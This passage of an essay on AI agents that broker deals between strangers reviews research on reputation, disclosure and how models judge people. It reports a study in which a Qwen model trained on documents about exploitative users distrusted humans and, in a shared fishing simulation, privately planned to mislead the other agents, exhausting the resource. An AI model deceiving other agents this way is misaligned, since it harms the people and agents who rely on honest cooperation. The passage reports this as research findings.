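Portable ratings would also spread mistakes. Mistaken entries in Tappan's ledgers harmed storekeepers wherever a wholesaler read them, and a malicious review on a furniture site could follow someone to a rental site. A cheat could also collect hundreds of good ratings by selling phone covers, then use them to sell a car that doesn't exist. Platforms have a commercial reason to refuse portability, since a seller who would lose his ratings by leaving is unlikely to leave.

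### Who gets the credit for a good deal

Even when a guarantee makes cheating pointless, it doesn't control everything a seller does. He may mention a scratch nobody asked about, or correct a mistake that favored him. Suppose 60 percent of honest sellers would volunteer such a fault, but only 5 percent of cheats would. A buyer who started out thinking the seller was as likely to be honest as not should then raise her estimate that he is honest to 92 percent, even if the platform would have refunded her anyway.

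An agent that handles all the messages between a buyer and a seller will usually hide the seller's conduct from the buyer. It could tell her that the seller pointed out a scratch before the agent asked about it, or that her purchase is protected. Both may be true, but only the first gives her a reason to think better of the seller. Telling her about the seller's disclosure would also take little extra work, since the agent already has the messages.

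The experiments by Kuwabara, and by Malhotra and Murnighan, support the idea that people who credit a protection for honest dealing trust less once it ends, but the experiments didn't test the effect of an agent's reports. A developer also has reason to prefer the message about protection, because it makes the agent look necessary. The credit has to be accurate. If the seller's agent mentioned the scratch, the buyer may wrongly credit the seller, as people in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues credited humans with the generosity of bots.

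### Whether the parties ever meet

People cooperate more when they can talk. In a 2010 meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Daniel Balliet found that communication had a large effect on cooperation, and that talking face to face helped more than writing. Zwirner and Raihani's pedestrians also helped more often when someone asked them directly. When two agents settle everything between themselves, people lose these conversations. A platform could keep some of them by having the agents agree on terms and the people meet for the handover, as happened in Project Deal.

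If the agents agree on a price before either side sees a name or face, people have less opportunity to discriminate than Airbnb's hosts had, although a seller could still back out on meeting the buyer.

It is less certain whether a handover changes anyone's opinion of strangers. Dealing repeatedly with one partner seems to leave no lasting trust, so brief meetings with many sellers may do more than a long acquaintance with one. Meetings also take time, carry some danger, and are impossible when the seller lives abroad.

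Lawmakers have so far worried more about customers who can't reach a company's staff than about people who can't reach the stranger on the other side of a deal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the chatbot bill, says of customer service chatbots that "everybody hates them". That version required large businesses to provide timely access to human support. Talking to an employee may calm an angry customer, but it doesn't put the customer in contact with that stranger.

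### How unequal the agents are

People with the weaker model in Project Deal got worse prices without noticing, and nobody has tested whether finding out would make them trust strangers less.

A platform could narrow the gap by lending the same model to both sides, but one company would then know both the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum, and would have to keep each figure from the other side. It could instead show both people the prices of similar recent sales before they confirm. This costs less and helps even when the agents are unequal, because the seller with the weak agent would see, before accepting $38, that bicycles like his sell for $65. It would not help with unusual goods that have no similar recent sales. There is also a case for leaving the gap alone, since people already hire better or worse lawyers, and a ban on better agents would remove a reason to improve them.

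### What the model itself brings

An agent that vets strangers needs a standard for bad behavior, which its developer may never have chosen deliberately. Suppose Ben refuses to help Carl, who has a reputation for cheating. Some people would think worse of Ben, and others would say Carl deserved it. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) put 43,200 short cases of this kind to 21 language models and asked whether the person who helped or refused was good or bad.

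Nearly all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse him, but their judgments of people like Carl differed. Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 under each of the four possible rules. In every encounter, one player could give up some of their payoff to give another player five times as much, and players copied strategies that earned more. Everyone agreed on each player's reputation.

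| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing him | Encounters in which people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | About 96 percent |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | About 75 percent |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | About 51 percent |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | About 24 percent |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Simple standing is roughly the rule Greif attributes to the Maghribi traders, who did not count it as cheating to cheat someone who had cheated. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

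The ranking changed when players formed their own opinions and didn't share them. If two people disagree about whether Carl is a cheat, they will also disagree about whether Ben was right to refuse him, and then about whoever refuses Ben. Cooperation fell to almost nothing under Llama's rule. It stayed at a moderate level under the rule used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which mostly ignored Carl's reputation and looked only at what Ben did. The best rule for an agent therefore depends on whether platforms share reputations. A strict rule could work well if everyone sees the same record, but it could do great damage if each platform keeps its own.

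When Pires and colleagues told some of the models in the prompt that their verdicts could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, all of those models moved toward image scoring. In the simulation with shared reputations, that rule produced less cooperation than simple standing, so an instruction meant to increase cooperation could reduce it. The models' verdicts also varied with names that suggested a person's gender or cultural background.

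The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict, though Pires and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown people do this. It measures how often simulated players help one another, and those players have no general opinion of strangers. The models it uses are well behind today's best. The finding most likely to last is that small differences in how a model judges people can have large effects when many people rely on it.

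Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, studied what a model expects of people before it interacts with them. They further trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar documents about how people use chatbots. The sets of documents covered the same tasks but gave the users different motives. In one set, researchers used AI to write literature reviews that would make findings accessible to the public, while in another they used it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

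The antisocial model, the copy that had read about exploitative users, scored much lower on the Yamagishis' questionnaire about trust in people in general. Kumar and colleagues also had the models play the sender in a trust game with $10. When the other player's record showed ten fair exchanges, the antisocial model sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial model, which had read about helpful users, sent about $8.60 to both. So where agents judge strangers, disclosing that one uses AI could reduce trust even when no human learns of it.

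After ten exchanges in which the other player had kept nearly everything, the antisocial model sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide the return. It was avoiding people in particular, much like the players in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment who preferred a lottery to a partner with the same odds. The prosocial model still sent the exploitative person $4.30, which looks more like gullibility than good judgment.

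A suspicious model also behaved badly itself. Kumar and colleagues had five agents fish a shared lake, where each could catch as many fish as it liked and the remaining stock doubled every month up to a limit. Five copies of the original model kept the lake from running out for the full 12 months. With one antisocial agent among them, all 15 groups ran out of fish, after 3.7 months on average. In the first month of every run, that agent privately planned to mislead the others. With one prosocial agent instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months.

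The antisocial Qwen model's low score on the questionnaire didn't carry over to every decision. With no record to go on, both newly trained Qwen models sent strangers more money than the original did. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, also sent less to strangers after antisocial training than after prosocial training, but it didn't expect less money back. Companies that release a model normally train it further, which could weaken such effects.

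But even when antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training material, the model endorsed their picture of users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent without them. AI companies publish reports on how people misuse their products, and those reports may end up in later models' training data. An agent that learned from them to expect the worst of people could turn away honest strangers, whom its user would then never meet. No one has tested whether this would also make the user more suspicious.

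The table grades the evidence on how each choice affects people's trust in strangers. "Moderate" means experiments on people support an important part of the reasoning, "weak" means the nearest tests are less directly relevant, and "argument only" means there is no relevant test.

| Choice | Likely direction for trust in strangers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that an agent is an AI | Down at first, perhaps more accurate later | Moderate for the fall, weak for the gain |
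| Ban paid ranking | Little change now, less disillusionment later | Weak |
| Make agents refuse to lie for their users | Up | Weak |
| Make developers liable, with a finding of who was at fault | Up | Argument only |
| Require personhood credentials | Up toward people who have one, down toward people who don't | Argument only |
| Let people take their ratings to other platforms | Up, if the ratings are accurate | Weak |
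| Tell users what the other person did honestly without having to | Up | Moderate for the mechanism, untested with agents |
| Have the parties meet or speak | Up | Moderate for cooperation, weak for lasting trust |
| Narrow the gap between the two sides' agents | Prevents a possible fall | Weak |
| Choose how the model judges people | Depends on whether reputations are shared | Simulation only |
| Keep the model from expecting the worst of people | Up, unless it becomes gullible | Tests on models, none on people |
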